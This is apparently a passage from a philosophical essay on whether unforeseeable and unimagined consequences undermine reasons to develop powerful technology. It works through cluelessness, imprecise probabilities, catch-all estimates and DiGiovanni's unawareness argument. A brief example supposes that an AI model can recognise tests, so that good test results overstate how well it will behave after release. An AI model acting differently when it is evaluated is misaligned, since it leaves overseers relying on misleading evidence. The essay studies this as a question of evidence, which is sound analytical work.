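This holds up fairly well by Nordmann's test. They speak of a "serious chance", not a certainty, and some of the steps they recommend would be useful even if progress stayed slow. Others depend much more on the forecast, such as starting on agreements about who owns distant star systems, which would hardly be urgent otherwise.

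Better decision-making also helps more once a danger is known. It could not have saved the ozone layer in 1930, but governments could have acted sooner after the chemists' warning in 1974, thirteen years before the Montreal Protocol. If technology advanced ten times as fast and governments still took thirteen years to respond, the equivalent of 130 years of technological progress would occur between the warning and the treaty.

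## Whether unknown harms and unknown benefits cancel out

People who want to build a technology can answer worries about its unforeseeable effects by arguing that, since nobody knows what those effects will be, they are as likely to be good as bad. The good and bad effects would then roughly cancel, and the decision could rest on the effects that people do foresee. If this is right, premise 3 of the argument against developing powerful technology is false, because large unforeseeable consequences would not weaken the developer's reasons.

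Philosophers have examined this reply most closely while debating an objection to consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are.

### Lenman's objection

James Lenman published the objection in his 2000 article "Consequentialism and Cluelessness". Shiller quotes its best-known story in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. A century before the birth of Jesus, a bandit named Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman named Angie. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Sparing her looked plainly good, but if Richard had killed her, millions of people might not have been murdered.

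Much smaller acts can have effects like this. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, imagines someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people's journeys by a few seconds, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A few seconds are enough to change which sperm reaches the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child does then counts among the consequences of the help, and so does everything the child's descendants do. Lenman's argument runs roughly as follows:

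1. If consequentialism is true, an act is right only if its total consequences, through all time, are at least as good as those of any alternative.
2. Most of these consequences are unforeseeable, and together they matter far more than the foreseeable ones.
3. So if consequentialism is true, we have almost no idea which acts are right.
4. An acceptable moral theory must be able to guide people's choices.
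5. Therefore consequentialism is not an acceptable moral theory.

A consequentialist can reject premise 4 and say that we sometimes lack the knowledge we need. That won't help a developer, who claims to have good reason to expect acceptable results. Giving up consequentialism won't help much either because, as Greaves points out, consequences carry some weight in any plausible moral theory.

In *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, Cowen describes another of Lenman's examples, about the Normandy landings. Commanders must choose between two beaches. One is probably much better for winning the war, but they have no idea which. They do know that landing at beach A will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks the dog gives them at best an extremely weak reason to choose beach B, since so much else is at stake. If he is right, the known benefits of a powerful technology may likewise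 be at best an extremely weak reason to develop it.

### Why the effects do not cancel

Some philosophers have hoped that the effects of an act die away over time, but the example of the old lady counts against this, because a changed birth leads to more changed births in every generation. Shiller defends a version of the idea that relies on chance. If someone puts the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffles fairly, the odds for the next draw are the same as before. Similarly, Richard's mercy may have made Hitler's own birth possible without making it more likely that somebody like Hitler would come to power. But Shiller's argument concerns routine acts, and a powerful technology changes the odds. Artificial fertiliser, for example, let the world feed billions more people, and later chance events don't cancel that effect.

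The effects might instead persist and cancel. To test this, suppose an act has 10,000 separate unknown effects, each equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm. Adding them up is a random walk, in which a fair coin decides whether each step goes up or down. If the total so far is *S*, the next total is *S* + 1 or *S* − 1, and the average of their squares is

½(*S* + 1)² + ½(*S* − 1)² = *S*² + 1.

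The average squared distance from zero therefore grows by 1 with every step and equals *n* after *n* steps, so the typical distance grows with the square root of *n*. For long walks the average distance is about 0.8 × √*n*, which is 8 units after 100 steps, 80 after 10,000 and 800 after a million.

Whether the act did good depends on the total effect, which tends to get further from zero as the number of steps grows. People understandably expect the effects to cancel, because this distance shrinks as a share of the number of steps, from 8 percent after 100 steps to 0.08 percent after a million.

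If the act also has a known benefit of 10 units, it does more harm than good whenever the unknown effects total less than −10. After 10,000 steps, this happens about 46 percent of the time. The total is between −10 and 10 only about 9 percent of the time. Real effects differ in size and are seldom independent, which often spreads the totals even more widely. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 percent confident that one act will turn out better than another.

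Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is always a fact about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. If you had gone to the pub instead of helping an old lady, later coin tosses might have landed either way, and so might the much more important chance events that determine who is born. Hájek thinks there is no truth about how they would all have turned out. If so, there may be no complete answer to whether the world would have been better without chlorofluorocarbons, and we have to compare the two possibilities using probabilities.

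### How they can cancel in expectation

In the random walk, each step has an expected value of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, so 10,000 steps also have an expected value of 0. The act's total expected value is therefore its known benefit of 10. Anyone who chooses by expected value can ignore the unknown effects, even though they will almost certainly be larger than the known one. This is a real answer to Lenman, but the act still has only about a 54 percent chance of doing more good than harm.

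The calculation assumes that good and bad are equally likely, and ignorance alone doesn't obviously justify that assumption. The usual justification is the principle of indifference, under which possibilities should get equal probabilities if the evidence favours none over the others. Applied without restriction, the principle leads to contradictions. Greaves gives the example of someone about to take a book from a shelf, when all you know is that each cover has a single colour. The probability that the book is red is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/4 if they are red, blue, yellow and green. Lenman, like many philosophers, rejects the principle for such reasons.

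Greaves answers that the contradictions rule out only the unrestricted principle. People reasonably use narrower versions all the time. Someone who knows nothing about a coin should give heads a probability of 1/2, and statisticians who analyse medical trials often start from a similar neutral assumption. A narrower version also applies to the old lady. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is a parallel and equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does, so it would be bizarre to believe one more than the other.

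In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim (2019) replies that cases like this are more complex than they look. The old lady may tell her grandchildren about the kindness, and they may grow up more generous and give to charities whose long-term effects are in dispute. There is no equally plausible story in which they become generous from hearing that a stranger walked past her. Yim concludes that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes.

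Yim may be right that purely simple cases are rare, but a faint, speculative tendency seems a weaker reason for doubt than a strong one. The objection is also a problem for critics of technology, because if we are clueless even about helping someone across a road, cluelessness is no special reason to avoid building powerful machines.

### Complex cluelessness

Greaves accepts that parallel stories are not always available. She calls a choice between two acts a case of complex cluelessness when it meets three conditions:

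- We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first act would tend to be substantially better than those of the second.
- We have some reasons to think that those of the second would tend to be substantially better than those of the first.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which probably affects the size of the population. That effect could easily outweigh the benefit to the children, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The arguments on the two sides are about different things, such as crowding and economic growth, so we cannot pair them off like the stories about the old lady. No plausible principle implies that a claim has a probability of 1/2 whenever the arguments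 about it are inconclusive.

Powerful technology fits the three conditions well. An AI system that could do most scientific research, for example, might speed up medicine, help people detect damage like ozone loss decades earlier, and make societies rich enough to afford more caution. It might also make weapons cheaper, give a few people lasting power over everyone else, and leave governments too little time to respond. Better medicine and cheaper weapons aren't symmetrical possibilities, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. The claim that the unknown effects cancel therefore fails even in expectation, because it depends on that symmetry.

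Greaves uses "unforeseeable" in these conditions to include effects that people can name but cannot confidently predict. The difficulty is therefore deep uncertainty, and outcomes that nobody has thought of add to it.

She also notices that ordinary decisions meet the same three conditions. People choose a career or decide whether to have children, and governments go to war or raise taxes, with weighty reasons on both sides and no standard way to compare them. Most people live with this and use their judgement. Greaves therefore suggests that the conditions may not fully explain why some choices feel so much worse than others. For the argument about technology, this means that if complex cluelessness alone were enough to rule out an act, it would also rule out most public policy.

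### Imprecise probabilities

One response to conflicting evidence is to pick a best guess and calculate as usual. Greaves allows that this may be correct, but Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, thinks a single exact probability would "radically understate the depth of our uncertainty". The alternative is to use imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, one for each interpretation the evidence allows.

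The firm with a new type of coolant was in this position, because the expected value of selling ranged from 80 down to −60, while not selling was worth 0. Greaves compares three rules for such cases:

- The liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on *every* probability function in the set. The firm may sell or hold back.
- The restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative has a higher expected value on *any* function in the set. The firm may do neither, so whatever it does is wrong.
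- On the supervaluational rule, an act is definitely permissible if it comes out best on every function and definitely impermissible if it comes out best on none. Otherwise there is no fact of the matter, which is the firm's situation.

Greaves finds the supervaluational rule the most promising account of why these choices are so uncomfortable. Under the liberal rule, choosing would be like picking between two identical bales of hay, which shouldn't be uncomfortable at all. But the rule that best explains the discomfort isn't necessarily the best one to act on, and the firm can't use the supervaluational rule to decide what to do.

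Mogensen argues that maximality, a version of the liberal rule, is plausible enough to take seriously. He concludes from it that someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children. The same reasoning applies to slowing a technology down. In an example from *a note against the maximality rule*, a person thinks the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk is anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. If reducing the risk would do as much good as increasing it would do harm, maximality permits this person to support the pause or oppose it.

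So maximality permits both the developer's choice to build and the critic's choice to stop. But permission to build does not satisfy premise 2 of the argument against development, which requires good reason to expect acceptable consequences. Anthony DiGiovanni has argued that our evidence about the distant future is so poor that nearly all such comparisons are indeterminate. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* invites replies to him and reports that there has been no definitive critique.

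One weakness of the approach is that the edges of the set can be as arbitrary as a single number. If the coolant firm had put the upper limit for the chance of a leak at 24 percent instead of 40, selling would have been the better option under every function in the set, and all three rules would have required it. Mogensen mentions sets with blurred edges as a possible remedy. Blurred edges would better reflect the uncertainty about where the limits lie, but the choice of where to put the blur would remain unsettled.

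*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding on the rest. In its example, a donation for bed nets is worth 10 to the child it saves, and a donation for a wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. Future people lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30 percent if the donor pays for a wish, and somewhere between 30 and 80 percent if the donor pays for nets. Paying for a wish is then worth 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6, while paying for nets is worth between −60 and 15, so the donor can't tell which is better. If the donor sets the effects on future people aside, nets are better, because they are worth 10 and a wish is worth 1.

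This rule matches how sensible people often decide. Kollin and colleagues admit that it can produce circular rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, though they argue that a careful chooser can avoid being exploited. It is a poor rule for transformative technology, because the large indirect effects are the main thing in dispute. Anyone following it would set aside both lasting damage to society and lasting improvement, and approve whatever helped people soonest.

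### How much a slight lean matters

Cowen thinks the argument from cluelessness is much weaker once we know anything about the large effects. Suppose commanders are choosing between two landing beaches, and beach A would be better in a windstorm. If a windstorm is unlikely but possible, they should choose beach A even if they know nothing else. Large known effects also matter, so if landing at one beach would kill a hundred civilians, they should obviously choose the other.

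This suggests that a technology with very large known benefits, such as a cure for a common disease, could be worth developing despite what we don't know. Burch-Brown (2014) objects in *Clues for Consequentialists* that larger acts will probably also have larger hidden effects. That seems especially likely for technology, since whatever lets a machine cure diseases on a large scale may let it do other things on the same scale.

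Cowen's point about slight knowledge is more convincing, as the random walk shows. If each step has a 51 percent chance of going up, the average total after 10,000 steps is 200 units, with a typical spread of about 100 around that average. The total is positive about 98 percent of the time. The average grows faster than the spread because it is proportional to the number of steps, while the spread is proportional only to the square root of that number.

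Burch-Brown's answer to Lenman is also statistical. We cannot trace the consequences of one act, but we can have good reason to believe that some patterns of action tend to turn out better than others, and we can follow those, much as a life insurer relies on death rates without predicting individual deaths. Burch-Brown notes that this works only if the events behave as if they had an underlying probability distribution. Dice rolls do, because the many small influences on them cancel out. It is hard to say in general when this happens, and harder for events that are rare and affect everyone at once.

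Neither optimists nor pessimists need to predict particular surprises. It would be enough to show that surprises from powerful technology are, on balance, beneficial or harmful. Optimists usually argue this from history, and pessimists from the nature of harm.

### The argument from past progress

Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before the age of five. Today fewer than one in twenty do, and most people are richer and better fed than their ancestors. Much of this came from technology, whose inventors foresaw only part of what it would do. An optimist can therefore argue:

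1. Past technologies have, on balance, greatly improved human life, even counting their unforeseen effects.
2. The powerful technologies now in development resemble past ones in the ways that matter.
3. Therefore they will probably improve human life on balance too, even counting effects that nobody can foresee.

The child mortality figures that support premise 1 are more complete than lists of disasters because they cover every child. They include deaths from polluted air and badly tested drugs, even when nobody traced those deaths to their cause. Better government and education also helped reduce child mortality, though they depended partly on the wealth that technology created.

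We can infer from the figures that the consequences were good overall, but not that the unforeseen ones were. If the foreseen benefits came to 100 units and the unforeseen consequences to −40, the total would still be 60. The optimist can accept this, since premise 2 of the argument against development concerns only the consequences as a whole. But the total might not be good for a technology with smaller known benefits or worse unforeseen consequences.

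The record also includes little about farm animals, and it cannot include harm that hasn't happened yet. In 1970, after forty years of use, chlorofluorocarbons would have counted as a clear success. Most of the harm from burning coal and oil will fall on people who are not yet born.

A more serious gap comes from survivorship bias, the error of judging a risky activity only by those who survived it. Imagine 100 civilisations that each develop ten dangerous technologies, each with a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. About 35 civilisations survive (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and historians in all 35 can report that no technology has destroyed their civilisation. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence, because survival is still more likely if the risks are small. Near misses help somewhat, since survivors can study them. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during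 the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, which suggests that the good record since 1945 is partly due to luck.

Even without this bias, a short clean record is weak evidence of safety. After 1,000 similar inventions without a catastrophe, we could be 95 percent confident that the chance of one is below 0.3 percent per invention. After only ten, the upper limit would be about 26 percent. Thousands of ordinary inventions have done no lasting damage to civilisation, but few of them were powerful enough to do any. Farming is one of the few past examples of a transformative technology. It benefited later generations after several thousand years, but many archaeologists think early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than the hunter-gatherers before them.

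The optimist's best answer is that surprises should lean towards the good because people choose what to do with them. Email spread because its users liked it, while thalidomide left the market as a sedative once doctors understood the harm it did. If people keep the good surprises and drop the bad ones, the overall effect will tend to be good even when each surprise is equally likely to be good or bad. This is a much better reason for optimism than a graph of rising life expectancy, because we can also use it to judge when the pattern should continue. People have to notice the bad effect and be able to stop it, and those who profit from it must not be able to ignore those it harms. Most household inventions meet these conditions. But the harm from chlorofluorocarbons went unnoticed for forty years, and a technology that advanced faster than governments could respond might meet none of the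 conditions, so Premise 2 is weakest for the technologies that the argument most needs to cover.

### Harms that come easily and harms that last

Pessimists often say that it is easier to destroy than to create. A watch keeps time only if all its parts work together, so a random change to one part will almost certainly make the watch worse. Bodies, ecosystems and societies also depend on many parts that have adapted to each other over a long time. An unplanned effect isn't designed to fit such a system, so it should do harm more often than good. For the same reason, most genetic mutations that noticeably affect an organism are harmful.

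The argument is persuasive about unplanned effects on living tissue, and would have been a fair reason to be suspicious of a new drug in 1957. It is weaker for society, which isn't tuned for its members' welfare the way a watch is tuned to keep time. Society had developed for thousands of years by 1800, and four in ten children still died. If large disturbances usually made society worse, the two centuries of them since then should have left us worse off.

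The frequency of bad surprises is also weak evidence about the total effect of surprises. If nine surprises in ten do 1 unit of harm each and the tenth does 20 units of good, the ten together do 11 units of net good. Penicillin came from a mould that had contaminated a laboratory dish, and its benefits have outweighed the losses from a great many spoiled experiments. Extreme harms can also outweigh many small benefits, so the pessimist needs evidence about the size of the largest effects.

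A stronger version of the pessimist's case concerns irreversible harms. If people delay a useful technology, they can usually build it later, but nobody can undo human extinction. Cowen imagines a disaster that kills nearly all intelligent life in the universe. Something even more wonderful might conceivably follow, but he thinks it would be silly to doubt for that reason that the disaster would be bad. Very large harms are therefore an exception to cluelessness, because we can be confident that they would be bad overall.

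The permanence of a disaster makes it worse only if the lost future would have been good. In a fair random walk, a rule that ends the walk permanently at −100 doesn't change its expected value, because the later steps are worth zero on average. If each step instead has a 51 percent chance of going up one unit and a 49 percent chance of going down one, it is worth 0.02 units on average, and a disaster with 10,000 steps still to come loses an expected 200 units. Optimists about progress therefore have more reason than anyone else to fear a permanent disaster, because the argument from past progress, if it works, implies that more would be lost.

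Supporters of development can reply that delay also causes irreversible losses. A vaccine that arrives in ten years cannot help a child who dies of malaria this year, and a civilisation that stops inventing may one day be unable to deflect an asteroid or contain a new disease. Some benefits are also close to permanent, such as the eradication of smallpox. These are good points, but most concern losses that humanity would survive. A large asteroid could threaten humanity's survival, but geologists think such impacts come millions of years apart, so waiting fifty years for a safer design would add very little risk from that source. A dangerous new disease, however, could appear much sooner.

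The possibility of final harm therefore counts against a technology only when there is a specific reason to think building it makes such harm more likely than waiting would. There is normally no such reason with a better refrigerator, but there is at least some with an AI system that can act on its own and get into other people's computers. Its developers cannot dismiss that reason by saying that unknown effects cancel out.

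## Deciding when some outcomes have not been thought of

Developers who know that their AI system can get into other people's computers can include that danger in their calculations, but not a danger that nobody has thought of. Decision theorists find this kind of ignorance, called unawareness, harder to handle than uncertainty about known outcomes. Some philosophers think it leaves us unable to say whether any act has better total consequences than another.

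### A table with a missing column

The standard theory of choice starts from a table. Each row is something a person could do, each column is a way the world might be, and each cell is an outcome. The person gives every column a probability and every outcome a value, and picks the row with the highest expected value.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give an example based on Australia in the 1920s, where an imported cactus, the prickly pear, had become a serious weed. A conservationist can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or keep uprooting it by hand.

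| | The moth eats the cactus | The moth does not eat the cactus |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus gone | Cactus thrives, money wasted |
| Keep uprooting | Cactus thrives | Cactus thrives |

The conservationist has left out the possibility that the moth will eat native plants. This gap doesn't show in the calculation, because the probabilities of the two columns add up to 1 whether or not the list is complete. The moth did clear the cactus, but some other pest controls that Australia imported ended badly.

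People can miss good outcomes too. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought importing coal was a reasonable alternative. The decision-makers did not consider climate change, which turned out to be one of the best reasons to choose hydropower.

Steele and Stefánsson count people as unaware of a possibility if they could not take it into account without gathering more evidence or thinking further. This definition covers both an engineer who has forgotten a possible outcome and a chemist in 1930 who has no idea that chlorine can destroy ozone. Both have an incomplete table of outcomes, although only the chemist faces an unforeseeable consequence.

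### Adding a catch-all

The simplest repair is a catch-all, an extra column for everything that nobody has thought of. Suppose that a company values developing a new technology at +10 and waiting at 0, counting only the outcomes it knows about. Let *c* be the probability that something else happens, and *v* the average value of developing if it does. The expected value of developing is then

10(1 − *c*) + *cv*.

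This falls below 0, the value of waiting, when *v* is lower than −10(1 − *c*)/*c*.

| Probability of the catch-all | Developing is worse than waiting if *v* is below |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −990 |
| 0.1 | −90 |
| 0.3 | about −23 |
| 0.5 | −10 |

If the probability of a surprise is 0.1, the company should wait only if surprises are, on average, at least nine times as bad as the known outcomes are good. If the probability is 0.3, a little over twice as bad is enough.

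The company can sometimes estimate *c*. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The method divides the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once by the total number of observations. If a regulator has records of 200 harmful side effects, and 10 are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next will be of a new kind is about 10/200, or 5 percent. The method assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a transformative technology. It also doesn't estimate *v*.

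So far the calculation has been unfair to developing, because it treats waiting as free of surprises. Let *d* be the probability of a surprise if the company waits, and *w* the average value of waiting if one occurs. Waiting is then worth *dw*. If *c* and *d* are both 0.1, developing is better by

9 + 0.1(*v* − *w*).

If surprises would be equally good or bad whether the company develops or waits, *v* equals *w* and developing is better by 9, even if both are −1,000. The company needs to know only how much worse surprises will be if it develops, not how bad they will be overall. Waiting becomes better only when *v* is more than 90 below *w*. Many surprises, such as an unexpected volcanic eruption, would happen whatever the company does, so they make no difference to the choice.

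This is useful if the company can estimate the difference. If it knows only that *v* and *w* are each between −200 and 200, the advantage of developing could be anything from −31 to 49. Developing may also make surprises more likely. If *c* is 0.3, *d* is 0.1 and *v* equals *w*, the advantage of developing is 7 + 0.2*v*, so the company should develop only if *v* is above −35. It then has to decide whether surprises tend to be good or bad, which is what technological optimists and pessimists disagree about.

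### Revising beliefs when a new possibility appears

Bayesians hold that rational people's degrees of belief follow the rules of probability, and that people should revise them in a fixed way when they get new evidence. The usual rule for doing this covers learning that a possibility they have already considered is true or false, but not thinking of a new possibility.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that when a new possibility appears, the ratios between the old probabilities should stay the same, a rule known as reverse Bayesianism. Suppose a firm thinks its coolant has a 90 percent chance of working safely and a 10 percent chance of leaking. Somebody then suggests that the coolant might damage the upper atmosphere, and the firm gives this a probability of 20 percent. The old probabilities shrink to 72 and 8 percent, which keeps their ratio at nine to one. The rule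 fixes only that ratio, so the firm has to arrive at the 20 percent some other way.

Steele and Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule. In an article on which they based part of their book, they ask you to imagine seeing your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner was supposed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party. You should now consider an affair less likely *relative to* friendship, because an affair is no longer needed to explain the visit.

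The same thing can happen in product testing. Suppose good test results have persuaded a developer that an AI model is four times as likely to behave well after release as to behave badly. The developer then realises that the model may be able to recognise tests. The good results are now weaker evidence, so the ratio should fall below four to one. Reverse Bayesianism seems reasonable when a new possibility does not affect the evidence for the old ones, but the most important discoveries about a technology often affect that evidence.

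In Steele and Stefánsson's model, the set of possibilities grows as a person becomes aware of more of them. Someone who expects to think of more possibilities later can add a catch-all for those, but not for everything that could happen. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people often know they will become aware of something new without knowing what. One of their examples is solar radiation management, a proposed way to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Even its supporters admit nobody can yet predict its effects on a global scale.

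Steele and Stefánsson also defend a principle they call awareness reflection. Roughly, people's present judgements should match the average of the judgements they expect to make once they are aware of more. Suppose the company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that somebody will discover a serious problem within a year, after which it would value developing at −40. If nobody does, it will be slightly more confident than now and value developing at 12. Today it should value developing at

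0.3 × (−40) + 0.7 × 12 = −3.6,

and not at 10, even though it cannot name the problem.

This is better than a bare catch-all because people can estimate the numbers from experience. A drug company may know how often similar drugs had unexpected problems and how serious they were. But the method covers only problems that people will discover within the period they consider. A refrigerator company in 1930 that looked ten years ahead would have correctly expected nobody to find a problem with chlorofluorocarbons.

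### De Canson's defence of the catch-all

Orthodox Bayesians need a catch-all because they take the set of all possibilities to be fixed. The philosopher Chloé de Canson illustrates this in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* with the example of someone who receives a wrapped book. The recipient thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. Learning about short stories divides up a possibility that was there all along, that the book is neither a novel nor poems. It doesn't make anything possible that was impossible before. De Canson concludes that becoming aware of something means becoming better able to tell possibilities apart.

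Many philosophers reject this approach because they see no principled way to give the catch-all a probability. Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability". Some would leave the catch-all out of the calculation, and others would give it an indefinite probability or none. De Canson argues that the difficulty is no reason to abandon orthodox Bayesianism.

This seems right about probability. People often have little basis for assigning probabilities to events they can describe, such as a war in fifty years, and nobody proposes to remove wars from the list of possibilities. But a company choosing what to build also needs *v*, the average value of everything in the catch-all. In 1930 the catch-all for chlorofluorocarbons included ozone loss and many harmless surprises. A chemist who accepted de Canson's theory could still have had no idea what value to give *v*.

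### The unawareness argument

In a series of essays in 2025, which he summarised in 2026, Anthony DiGiovanni drew a much more sweeping conclusion from unawareness. He addresses people who want to do what is best for everyone, however distant in space or time. The argument, which Elliott Thornley (2026) quotes in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, has three premises:

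1. The normative premise: total consequences justify preferring one act to another only if we have reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. The conceptual premise: if our understanding of the possible consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect this of either act, and no reason to expect a tie.
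3. The empirical premise: our understanding is that coarse for every pair of acts, at least partly because of unawareness.
4. Therefore total consequences never justify preferring one act to another.

DiGiovanni uses "coarse" to mean that even the outcomes we can name cover very different futures. One of his examples is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have bad goals. Suppose the research makes it 2 percentage points less likely that AI systems with bad goals will determine the long-term future, and 1 point more likely that well-meaning people will. Nearly all of the remaining point of probability goes to futures with a value of 0. If a future run by the AI systems is worth 0.7 and one run by well-meaning people is worth 2, the research has an expected value of +0.0058. If that second future is worth only 0.2, the expected value is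 −0.0122. DiGiovanni calls these numbers wild guesses, but thinks both 2 and 0.2 are admissible, since nobody knows what even well-meaning people would do with so much power.

His rule is that one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under *every* admissible way of filling in the details. The company whose advantage from developing lies between −31 and 49 therefore can't call either option better. It can't call them equally good either, because then the smallest extra reason for one would settle the matter. DiGiovanni imagines someone who has no idea whether a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe more or less likely. If an open letter in favour of a pause then grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, this person has slightly more evidence for the pause, but DiGiovanni thinks it should not be enough to decide the question.

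DiGiovanni relies on consequences about which we have some information, pointing in different directions, rather than on those about which we know nothing, which some people would treat as balanced. For example, the possibilities that have occurred to us are not a fair sample, because people notice the ones they find interesting or that their friends discuss, and nobody knows whether this makes our estimates too hopeful or too gloomy. When people discover a new danger, they also have to decide how much more danger to expect among the possibilities they haven't discovered, and there is no agreed way to do this.

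### Mogensen and the maximality rule

DiGiovanni's rule is a version of maximality, which Mogensen applied to the choice between donating to provide bed nets and donating to grant wishes. Mogensen concluded that a donor need not prefer the nets. His argument depends on how easily a distant effect can outweigh a near one. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least as much as a hundred million lives. If we cannot rule out that a donation changes the risk by that much in either direction, the children it saves hardly affect the comparison.

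Mogensen argues mainly from imprecise probabilities, whereas DiGiovanni gives more weight to outcomes nobody has described, and applies his conclusion to every pair of acts. Mogensen is also more cautious, claiming only that we cannot rule out maximality. He admits he cannot prove that a rational person's probabilities must be spread widely enough to support his conclusion. He appeals to the intuition that our evidence about the distant future is poor enough to require such a spread, and thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who denies this.

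He also acknowledges faults in the rule, including one that the philosopher Adam Elga pointed out. Suppose the chance of rain could be anything from 10 to 80 percent. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But the expected value of the first bet ranges from $12.50 down to −$5, and that of the second from −$7.50 up to $10, so maximality permits refusing each. Someone can therefore refuse both, and give up the certain $5, without breaking the rule. A government could make the same mistake by rejecting two technologies one at a time, when each would have made up for the failure of the other.

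Mogensen knows of no rule that is better on the whole. One alternative, comparing acts by their lowest expected value, would lead a careful person to accept both bets. He thinks such pessimism is rational but not required.

### Attacks on the normative premise

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, published essays from a competition to criticize DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that there were 76 entries. The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself. They awarded three prizes but withheld another, of up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because all three judges had already defended similar views.

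Thornley won first prize. In his main example, you are completely clueless about whether some statement is true, so its admissible probabilities range from below 1 percent to above 99 percent. You can choose a gamble that saves 100 lives if the statement is true, a gamble that saves 100 lives if it is false, or an option that saves one life for certain. By DiGiovanni's rule you can't prefer either gamble to saving one life, because each gamble saves fewer than one life in expectation at some admissible probability. Yet at every admissible probability one of the gambles is better than saving one life, so choosing to save one life seems wrong.

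Now suppose you toss a fair coin to choose between the two gambles. If the statement has probability *p*, the expected number of lives saved is

½ × 100*p* + ½ × 100(1 − *p*) = 50.

The coin toss is worth 50 lives whatever *p* is, so it beats saving one life under every admissible probability. Total consequences therefore do justify a preference under DiGiovanni's own rule. Under standard mathematical conditions, any option that is never best is worse than some random mixture of the others. Thornley concludes that people should avoid options that are never best, and may choose any option that is uniquely best on some admissible set of probabilities. In practice, he would pick the option that looks best on the probabilities he would give if forced to name numbers.

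This is a serious problem for the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it helps less with real decisions. Thornley suggested that a $5 donation could never be the best option because nobody could justify ranking it above both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter replied that this did not show $5 to be worse than either, and Thornley agreed that the test fails. Clifton objects that an option can be the best on one set of probabilities and terrible on another. Staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be such an option, if leaving to campaign for a pause is far better on other probabilities. Developing a transformative technology and waiting are also likely to be best on different sets, so Thornley's rule would permit both.

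Other critics say a rule of thumb can justify a choice without any thought of an idealised self. A sailor who cannot forecast the weather may reasonably trust the saying that a red sky at night means good weather. DiGiovanni answers that a rule of thumb gives us a reason only if we have grounds to believe it tracks the consequences we care about. The sailor has such grounds because others have tested the saying on many evenings. "Progress is usually good" has a much shorter record, and nobody can yet check it against consequences still to come.

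### Best guesses and degrees of preference

Many people object to the conceptual premise on the grounds that a best guess is better than no guess. Good forecasters give exact probabilities for wars and elections without a complete list of what could happen, and they do better than chance. They argue that if our guesses about the far future are even slightly better than chance, we should follow them. DiGiovanni replies that a good record on questions settled in months is only weak evidence of how well we can predict the far future, and that we have to weigh it against the biases in which possibilities we think of. He sees no way to do this that isn't arbitrary.

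That answer is strong against the claim that the guesses are accurate, but weaker against the more modest claim that they are the best available. DiGiovanni accepts that people have to choose something, but denies that this gives them a reason, based on total consequences, to choose one option over another.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, proposes replacing the yes-or-no rule with degrees of preference. Under maximality, a clear preference can disappear because the other option does better under a single set of probabilities. One of Vinding's measures, as Clifton explains in his judge's comments, divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Suppose developing is worth between −10 and 50, and waiting between −5 and 5. The midpoints are 20 and 0 and the half-widths are 30 and 5, so the preference for developing has a strength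 of 20/35, or about 0.57.

This fits how people talk about difficult choices, where one option can look somewhat better without being clearly better. But Clifton doubts that we know the ends of the ranges well enough to use such a measure, and the example supports him. If the lowest value for developing were −50 instead of −10, its midpoint would drop to 0 and the preference would disappear. The answer then depends on the worst outcome someone is willing to include, and for a new technology, the value of that outcome is often the estimate with the least evidence.

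### How coarse is our understanding?

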